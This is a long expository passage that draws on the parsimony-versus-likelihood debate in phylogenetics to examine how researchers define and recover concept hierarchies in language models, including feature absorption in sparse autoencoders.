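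Tuffley and Steel found a more exact link in 1997. They let every character have its own probability of change on every branch, a condition known as no common mechanism, and proved that the most likely tree is then the most parsimonious one. For two states, changes in both directions are equally likely, so no branch can have a probability of change above one half. To make a character as probable as possible on a given tree, set the probability to zero on every branch that needs no change and to one half on every branch that does. The starting state has probability one half, and each change multiplies this by another half. A character that needs *k* changes therefore has a maximum probability of

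$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k+1}$$

Under this model, each extra change halves the likelihood. The six characters in the animal table need 8 changes on the wrong tree (bat–swift) and 9 on the right one (bat–shrew), so the wrong tree has a likelihood of 1/2<sup>14</sup>, twice the right tree's 1/2<sup>15</sup>.

The model needs five probabilities for every character, or 50,000 for 10,000 characters. Felsenstein's example is the special case in which all the characters share the same values, and likelihood with this many free parameters goes wrong there just as parsimony does. Parsimony can therefore be inconsistent even though the theorem shows that it is a likelihood method. Calling the tree with the fewest changes the "simplest" also hides the fact that it is the best tree under a model with an enormous number of parameters.

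Steel and Penny concluded in 2000 that biologists can regard parsimony as a likelihood method when characters have no common mechanism, as might be the case for anatomical characters and some kinds of molecular data. For example, there is little reason to expect the evolution of teeth and wings to speed up and slow down in the same lineages. Sites in one gene have more in common, and a method that estimates each site's rates separately ignores what they share.

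Sober warns against concluding too much from any single model. Tuffley and Steel found one under which parsimony and likelihood agree. Believing that model is a reason to use parsimony but not a requirement, because the two methods may agree under other models too. Similarly, a model under which parsimony fails does not discredit it everywhere, but a biologist who trusts parsimony must assume that the data did not arise in that way. Farris accepted this when he wrote that parsimony presumes, "one might say", that Felsenstein's models are unrealistic. A preference for the simpler tree therefore depends on beliefs about the process that produced the data, even if the biologist never states them.

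### When the long branches are sisters

Defenders of parsimony also looked for conditions in which likelihood does worse, and found them by rearranging the branches in Felsenstein's example. In his example, the true sister of each long branch is a short one. If the two long branches are sisters instead, parsimony gets the tree right because it tends to join long branches. Siddall named these conditions the Farris zone in 1998.

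Siddall simulated DNA on a four-species tree with two long branches and three others of equal length. *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution* explains that he used the same simple model of DNA change as an earlier study by Huelsenbeck and Hillis, who had put the long branches on opposite sides of the tree. In this model, a branch's length is the probability that its two ends differ at a given site. It ranges from 0 to 0.75 because one site in four will match by chance even after endless change. When the long branches were sisters, parsimony recovered the true tree more often than likelihood, which tended to separate them. Siddall called this long-branch repulsion.

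Swofford and colleagues replied in 2001 that parsimony succeeds in the Farris zone because of its bias. It counts coincidental changes on the two long branches as evidence of shared ancestry, and in the Farris zone that conclusion happens to be true. Felsenstein's two-state model can be used to measure how much of the support is real. In the table, the probability of change is 0.4 on the branches to A and C and 0.1 on the branches to B and D, and only the history in the middle of the tree varies.

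| True history | Characters grouping A with C | Grouping A with B | Grouping A with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C are sisters | 1,492 | 432 | 432 |
| No pairs: the middle branch has length zero | 1,332 | 432 | 432 |
| A and B are sisters | 1,242 | 682 | 522 |

*Expected numbers in 10,000 characters. The middle branch has a probability of change of 0.1 in the first and third rows.*

Parsimony groups A with C in all three cases. This is correct when A and C are sisters, but 89% of its support for the group would remain if the group did not exist. The correct answer in the first row is therefore not evidence for parsimony, because the method gives the same answer when A and C are not sisters.

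The table also suggests why likelihood struggles with short sequences. In 1,000 characters, about 149 group A with C if they are sisters and 133 if there are no pairs, with a standard deviation of about 11. A method that allows for coincidences has only this small excess as evidence. *Using a Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural Network to distinguish Felsenstein Zone from Farris Zone* (Scherer, 2025) stresses that repulsion fades as sequences get longer, whereas long-branch attraction under parsimony does not.

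If parsimony joins two long branches and likelihood separates them, either could be right. In *Distinguishing Felsenstein Zone from Farris Zone Using Neural Networks* (2020), Leuchtenberger and colleagues trained a network to tell the two cases apart. They simulated DNA on both kinds of four-species tree, with 5,625 combinations of two branch lengths and 1,000 alignments (sets of matched sequences, each 1,000 sites long) for each combination. They grouped the 256 possible patterns of four nucleotides into 15 categories, such as "all four the same", and the network learned to infer the type of tree from the frequencies of these categories. To stop it from relying on the order of the species, they presented each alignment in all 24 possible orders.

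Scherer repeated the task with a newer kind of network and matched the original performance. One version classified about 87% of the test alignments correctly, including 90% of those from Felsenstein-type trees and 84% of those from Farris-type trees. Leuchtenberger and colleagues also applied their network to Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects. Parsimony had placed them with flies in the 1990s, and biologists suspected long-branch attraction. The network supported the now common view that they belong with beetles. However, it learned both zones from data simulated under one model of DNA change. If real sequences evolve differently, its classifications can be wrong for the same reason that trees inferred by likelihood can.

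### Likelihood under a wrong model

Likelihood methods often use models that fit poorly, which *A critical evaluation of deep-learning based phylogenetic inference programs using simulated data* (2025) gives as a reason for interest in neural networks that build trees. The best-known example in parsimony's favor is Kolaczkowski and Thornton's 2004 study of heterotachy, in which the rate of change at a site varies over time, so that different sites are fast in different lineages. They simulated two sets of sequences on the same four-species tree. Species A and C had the long branches in one set, and B and D had them in the other. They then pooled the two sets and analyzed them as one.

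They measured how long the middle branch had to be for each method to find the true tree in half of the runs. *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* recounts that likelihood needed a longer middle branch than parsimony when the two sets were the same size and the long branches were more than about 2.2 times as long as the short ones. The likelihood model assumed one set of branch lengths for all sites. The four outer branches look equally long when averaged over the pooled data, so the model allows for too few coincidences between A and C or between B and D. Parsimony scores each character separately, so if it would find the true tree from each set alone, it will also find it from the pooled data.

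That reply, *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* (2005), pointed out that lineages usually also differ in their average rates. Its simulations kept the heterotachy but gradually moved length from the branch leading to A to the branch leading to D, which took the tree from the Felsenstein zone to the Farris zone. For nine combinations of branch lengths, the results followed the familiar pattern, with likelihood more accurate in the Felsenstein zone and parsimony more accurate in the Farris zone. The paper concluded that likelihood is the better choice for realistic combinations of heterotachy and differences in average rate.

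Others changed the model. Zhou, Rodrigue and colleagues (2007) compared two ways of doing so in *Evaluation of the models handling heterotachy in phylogenetic inference*. One lets a site switch between periods when it can change and periods when it can't. The other assumes that the data come from several sets of branch lengths on a single tree, which is how Kolaczkowski and Thornton generated theirs.

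In a large comparison, *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models* (April 2026), Pisani, Giacomelli and colleagues show how badly likelihood can fail. They simulated proteins for ten species on a Felsenstein-type and a Farris-type tree. Sites in real proteins differ in which amino acids they accept. For example, a site buried inside a protein may tolerate only water-repelling ones, which makes coincidences there more common. Some of the models they tested used one profile of amino acid frequencies for all sites, and others used several. The table shows how often each model found the true tree when sites differed in this way and the long branches were five times as long as in the real data the simulations imitated.

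| Model | Long branches separate, 7,743 sites | Long branches separate, 30,942 sites | Long branches sisters, 7,743 sites | Long branches sisters, 30,942 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting single-profile model | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GTR, one profile | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten profiles | 29% | 18% | 99% | 100% |
| Best-fitting model with 10 to 60 profiles | 66% | 94% | 76% | 98% |
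| CAT-GTR, number of profiles set by the data | 66% | 98% | 92% | 94% |

Likelihood and the related Bayesian methods behave like parsimony when they use a single profile. They join the long branches whether or not these are sisters, and more data do not correct a wrong answer. When all the sites did follow a single profile, every model found the Felsenstein-type tree in all the larger data sets. Pisani and colleagues also checked the inferred branch lengths and found that, on the Farris-type tree, the single-profile models made the long branches too short and the branch uniting them too long. These models had attributed coincidental similarities to shared ancestry, so their perfect scores came from the same bias that Swofford and colleagues had found in parsimony.

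The best models had trouble too. When the long branches were ten times their original length, CAT-GTR found the Felsenstein-type tree in only 40% of the smaller data sets and 80% of the larger ones. Flexible models also need enough data. With 7,743 sites and the long branches as sisters, the models with more profiles did worse than the simple ones.

Researchers can detect a poor model fit in real data even when they don't know the true tree. They simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the original. For the real proteins on which the simulations were based, the GTR model's predictions missed the observed diversity of amino acids per site by about 11 standard deviations. Passing such a test does not prove that a tree is right, but this failure would have given a researcher reason to distrust the models in the first two rows.

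### Conditions both camps could accept

The two camps have never agreed on a common standard, but they agree more in practice than in philosophy. Farris wanted biologists to examine each character closely before counting it, and to treat a resemblance as homoplasy if separate evidence supported that. Felsenstein's calculations assume that the characters are independent. Both camps therefore have reason to distrust a tree whose support comes from several characters that describe the same adaptation.

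They could also agree to be suspicious when a method joins the two tips that have changed the most. Siddall and Whiting, defending parsimony in 1999, proposed removing one of the two and rebuilding the tree. If the other then moves elsewhere, the two were probably attracting each other. If it stays, attraction between them cannot explain its position. In 1997, Huelsenbeck had tested Strepsiptera differently, by simulating data on a tree that kept them apart from flies, with branch lengths estimated from the real sequences, to see whether parsimony would join them anyway. If parsimony would produce a grouping whether or not it is correct, the grouping deserves little trust, even if it is correct.

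Parsimony is most reliable when change is rare on every branch, no lineage has changed far more than the rest, and no internal branches are very short. Likelihood usually gives the same tree under those conditions. When branches are long, agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, because a likelihood model that is too simple can make the same error as parsimony. The agreement is stronger evidence if the model has passed a test of fit and the grouping remains when either long branch is removed.

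By analogy, a researcher who recovers a concept hierarchy could ask whether the method would have produced the same grouping from a model that did not contain that hierarchy. The biologists' results do not show that sparse autoencoders produce such false groupings.

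## Deciding what would count as a model's true hierarchy

Species have a true tree because their lineages split in a particular order, whether or not anyone can work it out. That is why Felsenstein could prove that parsimony can pick the wrong tree. In comments printed with *How stands the Tree of Life*, the biologist Ford Doolittle restates Darwin's hypothesis that species fall into groups within groups because they descended from common ancestors by a branching process. Genes and bones are both evidence about that process, so if they suggest different species trees, at most one is right.

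*The network of life* explains that bacteria and archaea did not evolve purely by descent on a single tree. They have one history, but its shape is closer to a network. Parsimony returns a tree even when no branching process produced the data. *The public goods hypothesis for the evolution of life on Earth* warns biologists against building a tree from data and then using it as proof that there is a tree.

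A model's concepts have no such history to recover. Training adjusts the network's weights together, and "labrador" never split off from "dog" as one species splits from another. A researcher can observe which concepts are active together, how their directions are arranged and what altering them does. Each of these observations may support a different hierarchy, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them the true one. Before calling a hierarchy right or wrong, the researcher has to say what it should match. The four main candidates are inclusion, geometry, use and agreement with a human taxonomy.

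### Inclusion

Chanin and colleagues use inclusion as their rule for features, meaning that a child feature never appears without its parent. A researcher can check this just by observing a model's activity.

The same rule can apply to words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept as a set of words and places one concept under another if the second set contains the first. This containment is a fact about vocabulary, so it could hold even if the model's activity did not match it.

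Grandien and colleagues allow looser links than "is a kind of". In the hierarchy they recovered from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, the children of "chicken" are roosters, hens and eggs. An egg is not a kind of chicken, but a picture of one is good evidence that the subject is chickens. The evidence can also be uncertain. A model may identify a racket with high confidence but not whether the sport is tennis or squash. In practice, researchers therefore accept a link that holds on most inputs, and the cutoff they choose affects the result.

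### Geometry

Park and colleagues derive an arrangement of directions that a hierarchy should produce. The last step of a language model compares a vector $\ell(x)$, which summarizes the text so far, with a vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\ell(x)^\top g(y)\big)$$

Let $a$ be the vector for "animal". Adding $a$ to $\ell(x)$ should make animal words more probable but should not change the odds of "dog" against "parrot", since both are animals. The addition changes their log odds by $a^\top(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{parrot}))$, so this quantity must be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, so their vectors $g$ must all have the same dot product with $a$.

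Now let $m$ and $b$ be the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". The difference $m - a$ separates mammals from other animals, which moving along $a$ should not do. The two must be perpendicular, and the same reasoning applies to the difference between siblings:

$$a^\top(m - a) = 0, \qquad a^\top(m - b) = 0$$

A child's vector is thus its parent's vector plus a perpendicular one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe "corgi" as "dog" plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. Siblings share their parent's vector, so they can point in similar directions. If $a = (2,0,0)$, $m = (2,1,0)$ and $b = (2,0,1)$, both conditions hold and the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.8. Park and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may have trouble separating features that overlap this much.

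They tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with 593 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings from general to specific. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as predicted. This holds only after whitening, a transformation that centers the word vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The technique also works only for the model's final layer.

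*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that the pattern appears almost everywhere. It found similar geometry for nonsense categories filled with random words, and even for word vectors from an untrained model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such as Gemma's 2,048, two random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. The paper also found that "joy" words looked perpendicular to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions.

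Park replied that the emotions plot was made without estimating a vector for "joy". When he estimated one, the cosine between the "sadness" vector and the difference between the "joy" and "sadness" vectors was 0.68, far from perpendicular. In controls that he and his colleagues added, replacing the parent with a random concept destroyed the pattern, so high dimensions alone do not explain it. But shuffling the word vectors, which gives each concept a random set of words, left the pattern intact.

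Let a parent's vector $w$ be the average of $N$ perpendicular word vectors, each with squared length $d$, and let the child's vector $z$ be the average of some of the same words. Then $z^\top w$ and $w^\top w$ both equal $d/N$, so $w^\top(z - w) = 0$ whatever the words mean. A child that averages "dog", "sandwich" and "running" therefore passes the orthogonality test if its parent averages those three words with "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

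To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The shuffled vectors then failed the test, with cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones still passed, so the geometry does depend on what the words mean. Without this control, a researcher could have "found" a hierarchy that came entirely from how the concepts were defined.

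A hierarchy that is really present in a model's geometry may simply reflect which words appear together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fit for a taxonomy of organisms, the co-occurrence measure falls by about 70% with each step of distance. They prove that if this measure depends only on distance, stays positive and keeps falling as distance grows, the main directions of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later. For example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

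This pattern appears in Gemma's word vectors and also in those of word2vec, a much simpler method that builds vectors from which words appear near each other. The geometry could therefore be a by-product of how people use words together, which makes it weak evidence that a model has any special mechanism for categories.

### Use

A hierarchy also predicts the effects of interventions. Changing "plant" to "animal" should affect the choice between plants and animals but not the choice between mammals and reptiles. Park and colleagues calculated these effects from Gemma's word vectors. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, multiplying the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average.

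Reptile–mammal pairs varied a good deal around that average. The standard deviation was 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a pair by more than three. The theory requires no change for any pair, so it describes the model only approximately. The calculation also covers only the last step, after most of the model's computation.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at the layers before that. They used hierarchies from five domains: locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms. For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the model's activity for a child, such as "Osaka", to its activity in a later layer for the parent, "Japan". Inverting the map gave a direction for each parent. They estimated the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. For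 locations, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania to predict Asia and Africa.

They tested whether the direction that best matched a child's activity belonged to its correct parent. Then they tried to steer the model. With the prompt "Paris is part of", for instance, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if Germany became more probable than France. For each model, the table shows the share of parents identified correctly before the slash and the share of successful interventions after it.

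| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 69% / 14% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 53% / 12% | 88% / 64% | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 62% / 19% | 92% / 46% | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 58% / 12% | 85% / 25% | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% |

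All four models contain information about parents, and a linear map can often recover it. The maps worked best when restricted to roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. But a researcher who can read a relation from a model may not be able to use it to change the model's answer. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified 80% of organisms' parents, but steering with them worked only 12% of the time. Directions learned in one domain often still identified parents in another, but steering with them worked much less well, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

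An intervention can fail even when the model uses the hierarchy, because the researchers may have found the wrong direction or used an unhelpful prompt. When Sakata and colleagues used simpler prompts with Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate rose from 62% to 83% for locations and from 17% to 34% for research topics.

They also report that the hierarchies have similar shapes across domains. By their measure, the average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and ordinary text with no hierarchy. This comparison is less convincing because they passed the hierarchical concepts through the learned maps but took the ordinary nouns directly from the model.

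The study leaves open whether these are the models' own hierarchies. The researchers supplied the parents and kept only relations that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They did not check whether a rival arrangement, such as animals grouped by habitat, would be just as easy to read. Their steering test compared only the old parent with the new one, but a hierarchy also implies that moving Paris from France to Germany should leave it in Europe. The location data also describe parts and wholes, so Paris is not a kind of France in the way that a labrador is a kind of dog.

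### Agreement with a human taxonomy

Comparing the recovered hierarchy with WordNet or a biological classification is easier than intervening, but it can mark a correct description of a model as an error. In one of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues recovered from CLIP, the concept "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. Swimming pools and billiards have little in common except a word, so the grouping is wrong about the world, but it probably describes CLIP correctly. CLIP learned from captions, and Grandien and colleagues think the shared word led it to group the images. If so, the grouping should be missing from DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The autoencoder that produced the "pool" grouping also put angels with birds, probably because both have wings and feathers.

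Sakata and colleagues' method correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans in Llama 3.1 8B, but then went on to "fish" instead of "mammal". They count this as an error. The linear map might have failed, or the model might really represent dolphins as partly fishlike, and a score based on biological classification does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Human taxonomies also have oddities. *Trust Evaluation using an Improved Context Similarity Measurement* (2014) notes that WordNet puts "mouse", "keyboard" and "laptop" at different depths, although electronics stores list mice and keyboards at the same level. Park and colleagues found WordNet's subdivisions of "animal", such as "chordate", so unintuitive that they made their own word lists for some illustrations.

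### When a concept has several parents

Like the bat, a dog fits under two parents, since it is both a carnivore and a domestic animal and neither category contains the other. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) explains that WordNet allows this because it too is a directed graph without loops. In a tree, the only path between two items runs through their closest shared ancestor, but WordNet can contain a shorter one. The path from "workspace" to "yellow" through their closest shared ancestor has 14 steps, while another path has 12.

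The other targets also allow a concept to have several parents. For example, every input that contains a dog could activate both "carnivore" and "domestic animal". In Park and colleagues' geometry, if the vectors for those two concepts are perpendicular, the vector for "dog" can be their sum plus a part of its own. That vector satisfies the condition for each parent.

Forcing such a graph into a tree can discard many links. For a standard TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues obtained an average of 2,120 concepts and 3,011 links, after removing links that merely skipped a level. A tree gives each concept at most one parent, so it could keep at most 2,119 of those links and would lose at least 892, or about 30%. Some of the links may be spurious, but a method that can only return a tree can't identify which.

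Much of the evidence for hierarchies in language models comes from data that researchers had already turned into trees. Park and colleagues kept one parent per concept when they compared children with parents. Nava and Wyart chose parents that made each word's path from the root as long as possible, and Sakata and colleagues used data in which every item has a single parent. These studies can show that a model's representations fit a tree fairly well, but they could not have detected whether the model gives a concept more than one parent.

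### Choosing the target by purpose

The right target is whatever must be true for the hierarchy to serve its purpose. If an engineer wants to suppress a concept and everything beneath it, the target is use, and the engineer should test that same intervention on the kinds of prompts where it will matter. If a monitor's alarm on "weapon" must also catch every "rifle", the target is inclusion on the inputs the monitor will receive. Geometry suits research on how a model arranges its concepts, provided that shuffled data fail the same test. A human taxonomy is the right standard for testing whether a model sorts things as people do, and in that case the "pool" grouping is a finding about CLIP rather than a mistake by the method.

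For any of these purposes, the target should be a graph unless the purpose requires each concept to have a single parent, as a menu for browsing concepts might. Researchers should choose the target before they draw the hierarchy. If they choose afterwards, they can usually find some standard that their result meets, even if the result came mostly from the method.

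## Why a sparsity penalty hides parent concepts

Feature absorption is a serious problem for recovering inclusion relations because it can leave the "animal" latent inactive on birds. Chanin and colleagues, who named it, attribute it to the sparsity penalty. An SAE can lower this penalty by using the "bird" latent to represent the animal direction too.

### The price of a separate parent

Suppose animals appear in 25% of inputs and birds in 5%, as in the earlier comparison of codes. The model represents an animal with a unit vector $u$ and adds a perpendicular unit vector $v$ if the animal is a bird. The SAE has two latents, whose decoder directions must also be unit vectors.

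One solution gives each feature its own latent. Another keeps $u$ for the first latent but points the second along the joint direction $u + v$. Since $u + v$ has length √2, the second latent needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct a bird. That reconstruction includes the animal part, so the first latent can stay inactive.

| Input | Share of inputs | Model's activity | Separate latents | With absorption |
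|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 75% | 0 | None active | None active |
| Animal, not a bird | 20% | $u$ | "animal" 1 | "animal" 1 |
| Bird | 5% | $u + v$ | "animal" 1, "bird" 1 | "bird" 1.414 |
| Average summed activation | | | 0.300 | 0.271 |

Both solutions rebuild every input exactly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty, which is absorption. The "animal" latent then responds only to animals other than birds. Because the two latents are never active together, a researcher who applied the inclusion rule would conclude that no bird is an animal.

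A standard encoder can produce this pattern. The "animal" latent measures the activity along $u$ and subtracts the activity along $v$, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for birds. The penalty also shrinks the activations, so the reconstruction is never quite exact. With the offset fixed at zero, absorption still gives the lower loss for every penalty weak enough to leave at least one latent active.

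Absorption lowers the penalty even when the directions aren't perpendicular. If the angle between $u$ and $v$ is θ, the joint direction has length 2cos(θ/2), and absorption reduces the penalty by 2 − 2cos(θ/2) for each bird. The reduction is 0.59 at 90 degrees, 0.27 at 60 and 0.07 at 30. It reaches zero only when the two directions coincide, because otherwise $u + v$ is shorter than the lengths of $u$ and $v$ added together.

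Absorption lowers the total activation on every bird input, so adding more data does not remove its advantage. The reduction is about 29 in 1,000 inputs with 50 birds, and about 29,000 in a million inputs with 50,000 birds. Even in a tiny sample, one bird is enough to make the penalty lower with absorption.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss, but their proof lets the decoder directions grow. They describe absorption by an amount δ between 0 and 1. The child's latent points along $v + \delta u$, and the parent's activation on birds falls to 1 − δ. At full absorption the child's direction has length √2, yet the proof still charges for an activation of only 1. The average cost comes to 0.25, and part of the saving comes from the longer direction, which is the loophole that the length rule exists to close. With the rule in force, the summed activation on a bird is

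$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This sum falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the reduction is smaller. Because the sum keeps falling as δ increases, training can move from separate latents to full absorption in small steps without ever increasing the loss.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that no other pair of latents beats both solutions. For two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the joint direction. A third latent would not bring the parent back either. Dorrell shows that an SAE with latents to spare does best with one latent for each ray on which the data lie, where a ray is a straight line out from the offset. Here the animals lie on two rays, $u$ and $u + v$, and absorption already covers both.

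A parent with several children can lose its latent. Suppose that five kinds of animal, each in 5% of inputs, make up all the animals in the data. With separate latents, the average penalty would be 0.50, of which the parent contributes 0.25 and the children 0.25. If every child's latent absorbs the parent, the penalty falls to 0.35 and the "animal" latent is never active. This is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Dorrell treats absorption as the same process with some kinds of animal left over, so the latent labeled "animal" represents only animals whose kind has no latent of its own.

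### Absorption in a toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with known features. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly as long as they occurred independently.

The researchers then made the second feature (the child) appear only with the first (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The first latent still had the right direction but did not activate when the child was present. The second latent's direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly, so the hierarchy caused the change.

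The penalty does not hide the parent when the two features are independent, because the child sometimes occurs without the parent. A latent pointing along the sum of their directions would wrongly add the parent to the reconstruction of those inputs, and no other latent could subtract it because activations cannot be negative.

Two further experiments relaxed the strict setup. One varied the parent's strength a little from input to input, and the other had the child appear without its parent 5% of the time. Both produced partial absorption, in which the parent's latent stays on but is weaker than it should be.

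| Experiment | True parent | True child | Child's latent | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

These numbers closely fit the unit-length calculation. If the child's latent has absorbed an amount δ of the parent, its activation should be √(1 + δ²), and the parent's latent should supply the rest of the parent. Setting δ to 0.78 reproduces the first three rows to within 0.01, and 0.33 reproduces the fourth.

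In the first experiment, an absorbing latent can only add parent and child in a fixed ratio. When the parent is stronger than that ratio allows, its own latent makes up the difference. In the second, the result depends on the strength of the penalty. The saving on shared inputs grows in proportion to δ, while the error on inputs with the child alone grows with δ². If the child appears alone on a share $q$ of its inputs, the two balance at roughly

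$$\delta \approx \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

for small λ. With $q$ at 5%, a λ of 0.01 gives an absorption of about 0.19, and a λ of 0.02 gives 0.38. A hierarchy with a few exceptions is therefore still at risk, and the risk grows as the exceptions become rarer.

TopK SAEs also absorb parent concepts, even though they have no sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a variant that keeps an average of two latents active per input, on data with 12 features, two of which were nested. Absorption frees an active latent to represent something else, which improves the reconstruction.

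### Where the S in "short" went

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent concept whose correct value they could check on every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. "Short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" should never be active without one for "starts with S". They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter directly from the model's activity.

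They then examined Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for this model. In one of them, a latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it doesn't activate on the word "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms activates instead.

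An ablation showed that the model was getting the S from inside the "short" latent. The researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter dropped relative to its average score for the others. Removing the "short" latent caused a drop of more than 6, and no other latent had an effect above 0.5. They then took out the part of that latent's direction that lay along the probe's direction. Setting the rest of the latent to zero had no significant effect.

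This part of the latent is easy to overlook because the cosine between the "short" latent's direction and the probe's is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent is about five times as active on this word, so it contributes about as much of the S direction.

The low cosine also suggests why the penalty favors absorption so strongly. If the probe's direction is the parent's and the rest of the "short" latent is perpendicular to it, the rest is about eight times as long as the S part. With the S part set to 1, separate latents would need a total activation of about 9.3, while the joint latent needs 8.3. Absorption thus avoids about 94% of the penalty on the parent's latent, compared with 59% in the bird example. This share approaches 100% as the specific concept adds more to its parent.

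Absorption could also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's output letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. The best SAEs gave substantial changes on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce some of these failures, because switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

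The same gap would be a problem for the monitor in the earlier example, whose "weapon" alarm has to catch every "rifle". The latent could look reliable in a test on a random sample of weapons and still miss one kind of weapon entirely.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure absorption of the kind seen with "short", Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that detect each letter. A letter may have more than one, because an SAE can split "starts with L" into a latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. They don't treat such a split as absorption, since both latents are easy to find and mean what they appear to mean. They include an additional latent if it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on these latents by more than 0.03.

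Next, they collect the words on which none of these latents activate but the probe gives the correct letter. For each word, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer. They count a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

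They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained themselves on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, they tested SAEs trained with a standard penalty and with TopK. The absorption rate varied widely from letter to letter, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate the problem.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, but report that other values within a reasonable range give similar results. A more serious limitation is that the rate probably misses many cases of absorption. It counts a word only if none of the letter's own latents activate, which excludes the partial absorption seen in the toy experiments. It also requires one latent to dominate, so it misses words on which several latents share the parent's direction.

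The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so altering the word's latents no longer affects the output. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing this ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This would work in every layer and could include partial absorption, but it would not show that the model uses the information.

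Published absorption rates are hard to compare unless they are based on the same definition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts absorption whenever the parent's latent does not activate on part of the child concept, without ablation. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, the collapse of several children into their parent's direction.

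### Why nested latents cannot be optimal

The calculation with birds compared particular dictionaries. Dorrell approaches the problem from the other side and asks what must be true of any dictionary that small changes cannot improve. His condition covers all the latents together. For a single pair, $d$ and $k$, that are sometimes silent at the same time, it requires that

$$1-\cos\theta_{dk}\ \le\ \max_{i:\,z_d^{[i]}=0}\ \frac{z_k^{[i]}}{m_k}$$

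Here $\theta_{dk}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, $z_k^{[i]}$ is the activation of latent $k$ on input $i$, and $m_k$ is the average of that activation over all inputs. The right-hand side is the highest activation of $k$ on inputs where $d$ is inactive, divided by $m_k$. Each latent must therefore sometimes be active without the other, and the further apart their directions are, the stronger that activation must be.

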